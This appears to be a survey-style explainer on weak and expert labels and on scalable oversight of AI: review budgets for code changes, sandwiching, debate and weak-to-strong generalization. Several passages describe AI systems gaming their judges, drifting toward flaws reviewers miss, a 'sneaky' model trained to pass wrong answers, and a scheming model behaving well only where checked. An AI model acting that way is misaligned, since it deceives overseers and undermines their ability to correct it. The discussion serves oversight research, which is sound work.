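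Classifiers are sometimes confident when they are wrong. Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on crowd labels were more than 90% confident on 2–14% of their errors, compared with 11–30% for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels. A rule that sends only uncertain comments to a person would therefore miss a larger share of the GPT-trained classifiers' errors.

Zeng and colleagues report that HyPAC cut costs by 78.5% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with sending every problem to the expert. The average error was 4.0%, against a target of 5%. On the other four datasets, savings ranged from 46% for logic puzzles to 86% for programming tasks. Using both models with the expert saved more than using only one, though by less than one percentage point on the logic puzzles.

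These percentages depend on how much an expert label is assumed to cost. Zeng and colleagues measure cost in tokens, the word fragments that a model produces, and count an expert label as 32,768 tokens, the longest answer they allow a model to write. If real experts cost $40 a label, the models would cost almost nothing by comparison, and the saving would be close to the share of items the expert doesn't label.

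The savings also don't count the calibration labels, and experts labeled 90% of the calibration sample. Leaving these labels out makes little difference when there are a million items to label, but it matters a great deal when there are only a few hundred.

Training on a dataset with 5% wrong labels can lead to an excess error of 10 points, because the wrong labels can make the best classifier look 5 points worse than it is and a rival look 5 points better. Random mistakes would be less dangerous, but the mistakes that get past an uncertainty threshold are those a model makes confidently, and they are likely to follow a pattern.

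### Sending preference labels to people or AI

Preference labels, which mark the better of two responses, can be divided in a similar way. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first label every pair with GPT-4o, then look for the labels that a person should check.

The method first trains a *reward model*, which scores responses, on GPT-4o's labels. It then ranks the response pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. Pairs toward the bottom fit the general pattern of GPT-4o's labels poorly, so their labels are more likely to be wrong. Where the reward model disagrees very strongly, the method reverses the label automatically. People label the pairs just above these, and the method then trains a new reward model and repeats the process.

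Each new training set includes several copies of the human labels, so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh them, and omits many pairs of doubtful quality. After people had labeled 6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with an assistant, the reward model matched human preferences on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o alone. On TL;DR, a set of summaries, having people label 7% of the pairs raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%.

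Xu and colleagues also used the labels to train assistants. The table shows how often an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the assistants' answers to those of the same model before preference training.

| Training labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
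| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The selected labels even beat a full set of human labels. Xu and colleagues think this is because human labels are noisy too, and their method filters out some of the noise.

Another test suggests that the choice of pairs doesn't explain the whole gain. With the same selection, but without copying the human labels or leaving out doubtful pairs, the reward model on HH-RLHF improved only from 75.0% to 75.8% over five rounds, while the full method reached 87.7%. In the comparison of assistants, the random human labels were simply added to GPT-4o's, and they might have done much better with the same copying and filtering.

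The ranking also misses errors that a labeler makes consistently. It finds labels that don't fit the pattern of the other labels, so it works well for occasional mistakes. But Resident B applies the wrong threshold every time, so B's labels would all fit the same pattern. The reward model would learn B's rule and place the wrong labels near the top. As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the top of the ranking, but that sample is less than 0.1% of the data.

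A weak labeler can also be accurate for some people and not for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a weak labeler of 4 billion parameters that uses a short profile of a person to predict their preferences. Three larger models also predict these preferences, and human labels go mainly to the comparisons where the small model seems most likely to be wrong.

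If the small model predicts a 90% chance that a response will be preferred and the larger models' predictions average 30%, the small model's expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. If the larger models' predictions also average 90%, the error is 0.09. The first comparison therefore has a much higher priority for a human label. The method can also give more weight to people whose preferences the current labels represent badly, or to a group that the developer wants to serve well.

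With simulated human labels for 20% of comparisons, the trained models recovered 75–86% of the gap between training on AI labels only and training on true labels only. When the human labels instead went to the comparisons where the small model was least certain, the trained models recovered 40–49%. The gap was small, probably one to two points on the study's scale. The three larger models could also have supplied better weak labels directly, but the main comparison didn't include that option.

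Choosing whom to ask involves a trade-off. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of the people, that group received over a third of the human labels. Its labels became 9 to 10 points more accurate on the study's scale, but average accuracy across everyone fell.

### Do weak labels still help when every expert label counts?

Many methods presented as learning from weak labels also use expert labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked what would happen if the learner trained on those expert labels instead.

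One study tested five methods for training models on weak labels, using eight English datasets whose weak labels came mostly from simple rules such as keyword matches. Without expert labels for validation, the models were no better than the weak labels. With the usual validation sets of 178 to 12,000 expert-labeled examples, the models improved on the weak labels, but a model trained only on the validation set outperformed these models in almost every case.

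On most of the classification tasks, training on 10 expert labels per class matched or beat COSINE, one of the best weak-label methods, which used the same 10 per class for validation. COSINE did better when there were fewer than five expert labels per class. Finding names in sentences took more expert labels, up to 400 labeled sentences on one dataset.

Zhu and colleagues then tried training on the weak labels first and the expert labels second. This did about as well as more elaborate methods, even with five expert labels per class. But with 50 per class, it beat training on expert labels alone by less than one point on six of the eight datasets. If an expert needs several hours to write good labeling rules, it might be better to spend that time labeling.

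They also found that expert labels helped most when about half of them contradicted the weak labels. When more than 70% agreed, performance dropped considerably. This is a good reason to look for the weak labeler's mistakes instead of checking examples at random, but doing so doesn't reliably help. When Shubeli and colleagues bought labels for examples where BERT and Llama disagreed, Llama was wrong on 40% of them, compared with 26% of randomly chosen examples. With 2,000 human labels, choosing examples by disagreement raised the AUC by about 0.03 when adapting to one dataset but lowered it by 0.018 in another case.

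Mallen and Belrose's results largely resolve the objection. They count validation labels toward the budget and use the same simple two-stage training, and a mixture of cheap and expert labels still performs best at $257. The remaining weakness is that they trained the weak labeler on 8,000 correct labels.

*Self-Train, Then Buy* is also convincing. Its training settings were fixed in advance, so every purchased label went into training. With 200 human labels, or roughly 100 per class, adding Llama's labels still raised the AUC by 0.100. Zhu and colleagues found almost no benefit from weak labels at half that number. Llama is probably a much better labeler than a list of keywords, which may explain the difference. The benefit faded as Zhu and colleagues predicted, but only at around 2,000 human labels.

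Hakimi and colleagues used about 180 human-labeled comments to decide when to stop training, even for the classifiers trained only on GPT-5.2 labels. Training on those comments instead of the GPT-5.2 labels would probably have given lower scores. Even with 530 crowd labels chosen by active learning, no encoder scored above 0.714, while training on the large set of GPT-5.2 labels gave scores from 0.718 to 0.771.

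The objection still applies to the 6–7% figure for preference labels. Xu and colleagues chose to run their method on a quarter of the data after comparing different fractions on human-labeled test pairs, and the figure doesn't count those labels. A developer with no human labels would have to buy some to make the same choice, or accept settings that might work less well.

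## How does this resemble supervising AI systems that may exceed human judgement?

Developers train AI systems partly on ratings of what the systems do, and careful ratings are scarce for the same reason a physician's labels are. Amodei and colleagues called this problem scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their example is an office-cleaning robot whose true objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on an inspection after every practice session, so the robot has to learn mostly from signals that are quicker to collect, such as whether the user looks happy when walking in or whether the floor is visibly dirty.

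Amodei and colleagues suggest checking the true objective occasionally and an imperfect proxy often. In one version, a robot sees its true reward after only a small share of its sessions, and it can choose which ones. An important part of the task is finding proxies that predict the true reward and learning when they are valid, which is close to what a difference classifier does.

They also expect occasional accurate inspections to discourage cheating. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's first reaction becomes a worse guide to the true reward, so the robot would have a reason to avoid hiding messes, but only if the inspector looks under the rug.

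### Too many actions, or actions too hard to judge

People use "scalable oversight" for two somewhat different problems, and *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both.

One difficulty in supervising AI systems is the cost of careful review. Suppose an AI agent fixes a bug in a company's software. A reviewer who reads the new code, the tests and the record of the agent's actions can eventually work out whether the fix is good and whether it opens a security hole. But the agent may submit thousands of changes, and the company can only pay for a few minutes of review on each. Better oversight then means reaching equally good judgments with less human time.

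The other problem is the supervisors' ability. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. They want supervision that still works when a model knows important things that its supervisors don't, or is trying to mislead them.

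The theory of weak and strong labelers requires an expert, O, whom the learner can occasionally ask. O exists if checking an action is merely expensive, but may not exist if the problem is ability. This distinction matters for most actions, though it makes little difference when checking an action would cost more than the whole project. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes the harder case, where ability is the problem, as a yes-or-no classification problem whose true answers exist but are usually unavailable. One of its examples is whether an agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions.

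When the problem is cost, the two fields match fairly well:

| Learning from two labelers | Supervising an AI system |
|---|---|
| An image | An action, such as a code change |
| The expert's label | A long, careful review |
| The weak label | A quick human rating or an AI judge's verdict |
| The difference classifier | A rule for which quick verdicts need a careful review |
| Label complexity | The review budget per action |
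| Excess error | Bad behavior that careful review of everything would have trained away |

### Reviewing 10,000 code changes

Suppose an AI agent has submitted 10,000 code changes and a company has 100 eight-hour days of expert time to review them. That is 4.8 minutes per change. If a careful review takes two hours, the experts can review 400 changes, or 4%.

An AI judge checks every change. Suppose that 200 changes are bad, meaning a careful reviewer would reject them. The judge flags 500 changes, including 150 of the bad ones, and misses the other 50. Of these figures, the company knows only the 500. The table compares four ways to allocate the 400 reviews, with changes picked at random within each group. The last column is the standard error of the company's estimate of the total number of bad changes.

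| Changes reviewed | Bad changes found | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 400 from all 10,000 | 8 | 69 |
| 400 flagged | 120 | No estimate |
| 300 flagged, 100 unflagged | 90 | 69 |
| 100 flagged, 300 unflagged | 32 | 44 |

Reviewing only flagged changes catches the most bad ones, but the company learns nothing about what the judge misses. The last option gives the best estimate but leaves about 168 bad changes in the software. The company should favor flagged changes if it wants to fix this batch, or unflagged ones if it wants to know whether it can trust the judge.

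Even if 100 reviews of unflagged changes find no bad ones, up to 3% of the 9,500 unflagged changes, or 285, could still be bad. Showing that the share is below 0.5% would take about 600 reviews with no bad changes found, which is more than the whole budget.

When bad actions are rare, overall accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a weak labeler will help. The judge in this example is wrong on 350 good changes and 50 bad ones, which makes it 96% accurate, but a judge that approved everything would be 98% accurate.

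### Testing oversight with sandwiching

If nobody can check a future system's answers, researchers need another way to test whether an oversight method works. Bowman and colleagues develop a proposal that Cotra made in 2021, called *sandwiching*. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help. Once the non-experts think they have succeeded, the experts check the results.

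In their illustration, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. The model has learned from a great deal of medical research, but also from debunked studies and uninformed posts. Everyone may be in a similar position when supervising a more capable system, but in this case someone can tell the non-experts afterwards whether they were right.

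Experts in a sandwiching experiment only grade the outcome, whereas in active learning an expert, such as a hospital's physician, supplies labels that correct the learner during training. If a method keeps passing, researchers hope people can eventually use it where no expert is available.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter chat model. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, either from the MMLU exams or about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult. They could question the model however they liked.

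| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did much better than either did alone. Participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic, and they asked about each answer separately to see if the model contradicted itself. This is an informal version of learning where a weak labeler makes mistakes. Participants were also overconfident. The group was right on 81% of the exam questions where it reported the highest confidence on the scale.

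The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded from each group a fifth participant who had done better alone than the model. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do in the situation the experiment is meant to imitate.

Sandwiching also stops working once the model overtakes the experts. GPT-4o-mini scored 92% on these same exams in Mallen and Belrose's experiments, so researchers can no longer use them to sandwich a good model. Leike points out more generally that researchers will eventually run out of more expert people to hire.

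### Better labels, or better learning from poor ones

On the AI Alignment Forum, Ansh Radhakrishnan distinguishes two ways to train a system that is more capable than its labelers. Developers can improve the labels, often by having AI systems help the person judging. Or they can accept poor labels and try to make the strong model learn the right thing from them, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. Radhakrishnan uses "scalable oversight" only for the first approach, but argues that researchers should treat the two as one line of work and compare them.

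They can also be combined. In one of Radhakrishnan's examples, a model criticizes two of its own answers, then a person chooses between them and says how confident they are. The developer trains only on the confident comparisons. In another, a person splits a task into parts and gives them to copies of a weaker model. A stronger model learns to imitate this whole setup, with some noise added to the labels in the hope that it learns the task rather than the setup's quirks.

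The evidence that AI help improves human labels is mixed. At OpenAI, Leike and colleagues trained models to point out bugs that people had planted in code. These critics missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT. The team then asked people to tell working code from broken code without running it. People with a critic's help did better on average, but the difference was small enough that it could have been noise. Leike expected a better model to give a clearer result.

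Planted bugs also give the developer a reliable label without a careful review. If someone deliberately damages a piece of code, the damaged version is almost certainly worse than the original, even if nobody can say how good the original was. Leike warns that the results depend on how natural the planted flaws are, and a judge that finds planted bugs may still miss the ones an AI agent would produce.

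### Debate with a fixed number of human judgments

Debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, reduces the work for people further. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that under certain conditions the judge needs to make only a fixed number of judgments, however long the argument is.

Their motivating example is a legal contract written by a language model. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, so every passage must be right, but no developer can pay lawyers to read thousands of long contracts in full. In the simplest form of debate, the work goes like this:

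1. System A writes out its answer and every step of the reasoning behind it.
2. System B looks for a mistake and names one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else. If the step is wrong, B wins, and otherwise A wins.

If A's answer is right and A has argued honestly, B has no wrong step to name. If the answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and a capable B can find it. B directs the expert to the part of a long argument where expert judgment matters, as active learning does with a large set of images. In the code example, the budget of 4.8 minutes per change is far too short for a two-hour review, but it might be enough to judge one disputed step.

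People judge the same thing differently, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyze a version in which A predicts how people would judge each step. Suppose A is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out, predicting that three quarters of people would call it clearly flawed. If B objects, the developer asks human raters whether the study is clearly flawed. A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three quarters.

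The number of judgments in this version grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in human judgment. If shifting the probability of every judgment by one percentage point can shift the probability of the final answer by at most two points, K is 2. For an argument of 10,000 steps, K has to be well below 100 for debate to reduce the number of judgments needed. Very long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on a close call would not meet this condition.

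As with Zhang and Chaudhuri's method, the constants are very large. The published protocol requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment even when K = 1. The theorem shows that this number needn't grow with the length of the argument, but not that collecting so many samples is practical.

Two of the conditions limit debate to cases where the obstacle is the human time required. A person must be able to check the whole argument, given enough time, and the AI systems must predict human judgments very accurately. If no argument can be checked this way, a dishonest debater may be able to quickly produce one with a flaw that would take an honest debater impossibly long to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens if the judge is consistently wrong about some kinds of step. A debater could then win by steering the argument toward those steps, so Resident B's type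 of mistake would be as dangerous in debate as it is in training.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects to early debate theory's assumption that AI systems could solve even the hardest cases of problems that would take any known method an astronomically long time. No computer is likely to do that, however capable. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, but probably only because it has learned what natural proteins are like. The paper concludes that oversight theory should start from learning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already removed part of the difficulty with a protocol in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation.

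### When the experts are wrong

Treating the physician's labels as correct becomes a problem when the learner is better than the physician. Suppose a physician mislabels 5% of images. One classifier makes the same mistakes as the physician and no others, and a second makes mistakes on a different 2%. Measured against the physician's labels, the first has an error of 0% and the second 7%. A learner that follows the physician will choose the first classifier, which is worse, and more of the physician's labels will increase its confidence in that choice.

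Something like this happened to Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) when they built *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best AI agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several of these answers wrong. When they checked again with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, the agent's answers turned out to be right.

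The physicists could settle these disagreements because they could redo the calculations. They noticed the errors only because the agent's answers differed from the expert's, so a mistake that both made would probably have gone unnoticed. In the code example, reviewers and an AI agent that had learned the same insecure habit would agree that an unsafe change was fine.

Even the physician in Zhang and Chaudhuri's example no longer looks like an obvious choice of expert. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that its system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the test, whose 304 hard cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.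 The physician or AI system asks questions and orders medical tests, and a language model with access to the case file reveals only the information requested.

These results don't show that the system is better than the best available doctors. Park Jeong-min (2026), in the Korean news site iNews24, reports criticism that hospitals would give such hard cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that a simulation can't show what would happen to patients. But a hospital that trained its classifier to agree with a generalist could now be treating the less accurate of its two sources as the standard.

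The study could detect this because it compared both sides with the diagnosis recorded for each case. A hospital can sometimes do the same by waiting for a biopsy or to see how the disease progresses. The confirmed diagnosis then becomes the expert label, and the physician becomes one of the weak labelers. Many of the things people want from AI systems, such as sound legal strategy or good research, may have no confirmed answer to wait for.

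### When a system learns what its judge misses

Resident C misses the same lesions whatever the classifier does. In Zhang and Chaudhuri's problem, the images come from a fixed source, so the learner can't change how often the resident sees each kind. An AI system in training, by contrast, produces the work its judge rates, so it can drift toward work that the judge mistakenly rates highly.

In the code example, the judge caught 150 of the 200 bad changes. Suppose the company trains the agent to produce changes that the judge approves. The agent stops making the kinds of bad change that the judge catches, but the kinds it misses bring no penalty and may be easier to produce than good work. If those increase from 50 to 100, the agent still makes half as many bad changes as before. But the judge now catches almost none of them, so its verdicts make the agent look nearly perfect.

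*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes this as an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, the amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses may be a good sign of how much it cleans, until the robot is rewarded for using bleach and starts pouring it down the drain.

Leike reports an experiment in which OpenAI trained a model to solve grade-school math problems, rewarding it only for correct answers, and gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right. The judges became less accurate as training went on, even though nothing in the training rewarded the model for fooling them. Its solutions apparently became harder to follow.

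The team then trained three models together: an "honest" one to write correct solutions that a small checking model would accept, a "sneaky" one to get wrong solutions accepted, and the checker to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. This training helped people judge the honest model's solutions faster and more accurately. But the honest model solved fewer problems than it could have with ordinary training. Leike thought it might help to let the model work out an answer privately before writing a readable solution, but the team had not tried this.

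A difference classifier trained on last month's output may be out of date. The doubly robust estimate is more reliable here, as long as experts check a random sample of the system's current output. They have to keep checking for as long as the training continues, so their reviews become a running cost.

### Longer and unfamiliar tasks

The guarantees for active learning also require new examples to resemble the ones experts labeled. AI systems are taking on longer tasks too quickly for this to be a safe assumption. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person as long as 27 hours. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

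If checking a 27-hour task meant redoing it, 100 expert days would cover 30 checks. If checking took a tenth as long as doing the task, they would cover about 300. Either way, if checking time grows in proportion to task length, another year at the same pace would reduce the number of checks about tenfold. The company can't skip the checks, because the model fails half the time on 27-hour tasks.

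METR's figure is for tasks with checkable answers, and many of those tasks need no expert reviewer. Tasks that require judgment are harder to check and to automate. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI judges may therefore be least reliable on the tasks where developers most need them.

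Radhakrishnan suggests getting around this by training on fields that are just as hard but easier to check. For example, designing secure cryptography may be about as hard as AI safety research, but people have made more progress on it and can judge the results better. A developer could buy expert labels in fields where they are reliable and hope that what the model learns carries over to fields where they are not. Radhakrishnan thinks this will probably be easier than generalizing from easy tasks to hard ones, but says it is far from guaranteed. A model scheming against its developers could also recognize the checkable fields and behave well only in those.

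### When no budget is enough

For some questions, even 100 expert days on a single action would not produce a trustworthy answer. The doubly robust correction can't help with these because there is no trustworthy expert label for it to use. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this also makes oversight methods hard to test, since the tasks that need them are by definition ones that people struggle to evaluate. If a system trained this way appears to misbehave, its supervisors may not be able to tell whether the mistake is the system's or their own.

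*Foundational Challenges* also doubts that AI judges can fill the gap. A judge that isn't reliably aligned may have hidden biases, or a more capable system may learn to exploit it.

The post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* makes a similar objection and calls the argument for AI-assisted oversight circular. Developers would conclude that a system is safe because a safe assistant helped them judge it, but nobody has yet shown how to build the first safe assistant. The post recommends training AI systems only for simpler tasks that people feel able to judge without AI help. If developers followed this advice, scalable oversight would mostly make AI systems more capable. The post allows for AI-assisted judgement as a second filter, with developers releasing a system only if unaided people also consider it safe.

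One commenter on the post argues that the danger comes from building very capable models at all, whether or not anyone trains them for complex tasks. Developers who have no good way to judge complex work will train these models on whatever results they can measure, and the models will become good at manipulating those measurements. The commenter would prefer a norm against building models that capable. Another commenter argues that companies will want better supervision for commercial reasons, so safety researchers could leave that research to them and work on something else.

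The circularity objection is much weaker when experts can judge the work but their time is expensive. They can check a random sample of the assistant's verdicts, which gives the argument a starting point that doesn't depend on trusting any AI system. Debate doesn't require trusting both systems either, although one of them has to argue honestly and well. The objection still applies when experts can't judge the work reliably. Leike responds that judging work is usually easier than producing it, so people might be able to supervise an AI system somewhat better than themselves at alignment research, then use its work to supervise the next one. This still depends on whether people can recognize good alignment research, which Leike calls a really difficult question.

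## Can a strong model learn from weak labels alone?

When nobody can judge a system's work reliably, the learner has no expert labels to correct the weak ones. It may still do better than its labeler if it has already learned most of what the task requires. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by having small language models label examples for much larger ones. The small model stands in for a human supervisor, and the large one for a future system more capable than its supervisors. "Strong" here describes the learner, not the labeler. Researchers often call the small model the teacher and the large one the student.

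The hope is that the strong model doesn't have to learn anything new from the weak labels. A model that can write complicated code has probably also learned to tell whether code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which question the model should answer. Mallen and Belrose gave the same explanation for why a few hundred expert labels can be enough.

### Performance gap recovered

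Each experiment involves three training runs:

1. Burns and colleagues train a small model on expert labels. This is the teacher, and it labels a fresh set of examples.
2. They train a large pretrained model on the teacher's labels. This is the student.
3. They train the same large model on expert labels, to find the ceiling that the student could have reached.

The *performance gap recovered* is

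PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

PGR is 0 if the student matches the teacher, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than the teacher.

The four residents from the threshold example can serve as teachers. Suppose the physician always uses a threshold of 0.60, and the student picks the threshold that best fits a very large number of one resident's labels. A student trained on the physician's labels instead would always be right, so the ceiling is 100%.

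| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong at random on 10%) | 90% | 100% | 1 |
| B (uses 0.70) | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| C (wrong from 0.60 to 0.64 and from 0.80 to 0.90) | 86% | 96% | 0.71 |
| D (wrong from 0.58 to 0.62) | 96% | 98% | 0.5 |

For C, the best-fitting threshold is 0.64, and PGR is (96 − 86)/(100 − 86) = 0.71. C is the least accurate of the four, but its student recovers more of the gap than B's or D's.

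PGR is noisy when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is small. If the gap is 2 points, a 1-point fluctuation in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.5.

Burns and colleagues avoided expert labels only when training the student. They used expert labels to train the teacher, to calculate PGR, and to check their methods many times during development. They kept GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks out of development.

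### Results by task

The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as science questions and ethics | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
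| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, and up to about 0.4 or more when teacher and student are close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

Of the three tasks, the preference task is the closest to how developers supervise AI systems today, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues raised its PGR by 0.1 to 0.2 by first training the student to predict the text of the responses, without using labels for which ones people preferred.

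In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap from a given teacher. *Bootstrapping* helped, with the teacher labeling examples for a slightly larger model, which labels examples for a still larger one, and so on up to the student. It made little difference on the language tasks and none on preferences.

The largest improvement came from a *confidence loss*, which lets the student disagree with its teacher. Ordinary training pushes the student's prediction toward the teacher's. The confidence loss pushes it toward

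(1 − α) × (teacher's prediction) + α × (student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1),

where α is usually 0.5. Suppose the teacher gives an answer an 80% chance of being right and the student gives it 10%. The target is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4, so the student learns to lean toward "wrong" even though the teacher said "right". If the teacher were completely certain, the target would be 0.5 and favor neither side.

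With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80. It slightly hurt smaller students, perhaps because it also reinforces a student's confident mistakes, and smaller students probably make more of them.

### Errors the student cannot represent

C's student labels the unrecognized lesions correctly because no threshold can classify an image at 0.70 as diseased and one at 0.85 as healthy. It copies the borderline mistakes because a threshold of 0.64 fits them perfectly. The *misfit* is the share of images on which the student still disagrees with its teacher after training. It is 10% for A and C, 2% for D and zero for B, and in each case it equals the student's gain over the teacher in percentage points.

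Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a similar relation for numerical predictions, such as a patient's risk of disease. With mean squared error as the measure,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

If the teacher's error is 0.05 and the misfit is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.03. The theorem has three conditions:

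- The student's class is *convex*, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. This holds if training changes only the model's last linear layer.
- The class contains the true function, so it is realizable for the task itself.
- The student finds the function in its class that fits the teacher best over all possible examples.

In the proof, each function is a point, and the squared distance between two points is their mean squared difference. The student is the point in its class closest to the teacher. Because the class is convex, it contains the line segment from the student to the truth. If the angle at the student between the truth and the teacher were less than 90 degrees, a short step along that segment would bring the student closer to the teacher, which is impossible. So the angle is at least 90 degrees, and by Pythagoras's theorem the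 squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the bound weakens quickly. If the best function in the class has a squared error of ε, the bound grows by a term on the order of √ε. An ε of 0.0001 can add about 0.01, which is half the misfit in the example. Another term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels.

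*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, but for cross-entropy loss, not accuracy. The result can fail for accuracy when the class does not contain the true rule. For example, a student limited to thresholds and taught by the earlier resident who erred at random only between 0.40 and 0.60 would have a misfit of 11% but be 11 points less accurate than the resident.

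A developer can measure misfit without expert labels by comparing the student's predictions with the teacher's. But a large misfit could mean either that the student has avoided the teacher's mistakes or that it has failed to learn the task. To tell which, the developer needs to know whether the conditions hold or have an expert check some examples.

### Similar examples with better labels

A large neural network can represent nearly any mistake, so the student's limits can't be the whole explanation. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points to how a pretrained model groups similar examples. Its teacher is a simple rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", and negative if it appears less often. If the counts are equal, the rule gives no label.

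A student that only weighs individual words can copy this rule exactly and gain nothing, but one that uses a pretrained model's representation of the text tends to give a review and its paraphrases the same label. Suppose the rule labels a negative review positive because it calls a film "an incredible waste of time". Many correctly labeled negative reviews make the same complaint in other words. If the student copied the mistake, it would probably get those wrong too and fit the teacher's labels worse overall.

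This only works if the mislabeled reviews have enough correctly labeled neighbors. Lang and colleagues measure this with a number c. Take any sizable group of correctly labeled reviews that the student could get right, and suppose it makes up a share s of all the correctly labeled ones. Its neighbors must then include more than a share c × s of the mislabeled reviews. If the teacher's error rate is α and the student always gives neighbors the same label, then under some further conditions

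student's error ≤ (disagreement with the teacher) + α(1 − 1.5c).

The student is therefore certain to beat the teacher if the two disagree on less than 1.5cα of the reviews. The table applies this condition to the reviews the rule labeled, using the worst of five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error, α | 11% | 33% |
| Measured c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
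| Limit on disagreement, 1.5cα | 14% | 25% |
| Actual disagreement | 12% | 29% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews, where the condition held, but made no net correction on positive reviews, where it failed. On reviews the rule had left unlabeled, the student did much better than guessing, with errors of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones. The rule needed no expert labels, so the student learned from weak labels alone. But measuring c required knowing which of the rule's labels were wrong.

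A student can also learn features that its teacher ignores. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) gives the example of a dog's face, which is easy to learn, and its tail, which is harder. A teacher that recognizes only faces will correctly label pictures that show both. The student can learn about tails from those pictures and then recognize a dog from its tail alone, where the teacher has to guess.

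Oh and colleagues simulated this with artificial data in which 30% of examples had only the hard feature. The teacher guessed on those and was 85% accurate overall. A student trained on 2,000 of its labels did better.

### When the student copies the teacher

The same simulation shows two ways to fail. With only 75 weak labels, the student memorized them and was no better than its teacher on new examples. With 20,000, it was almost perfect early in training, when it still disagreed with the teacher on the mislabeled examples. As training continued, it fit those too, and its accuracy dropped back toward the teacher's. It is therefore more important to stop training at the right time when there are many weak labels.

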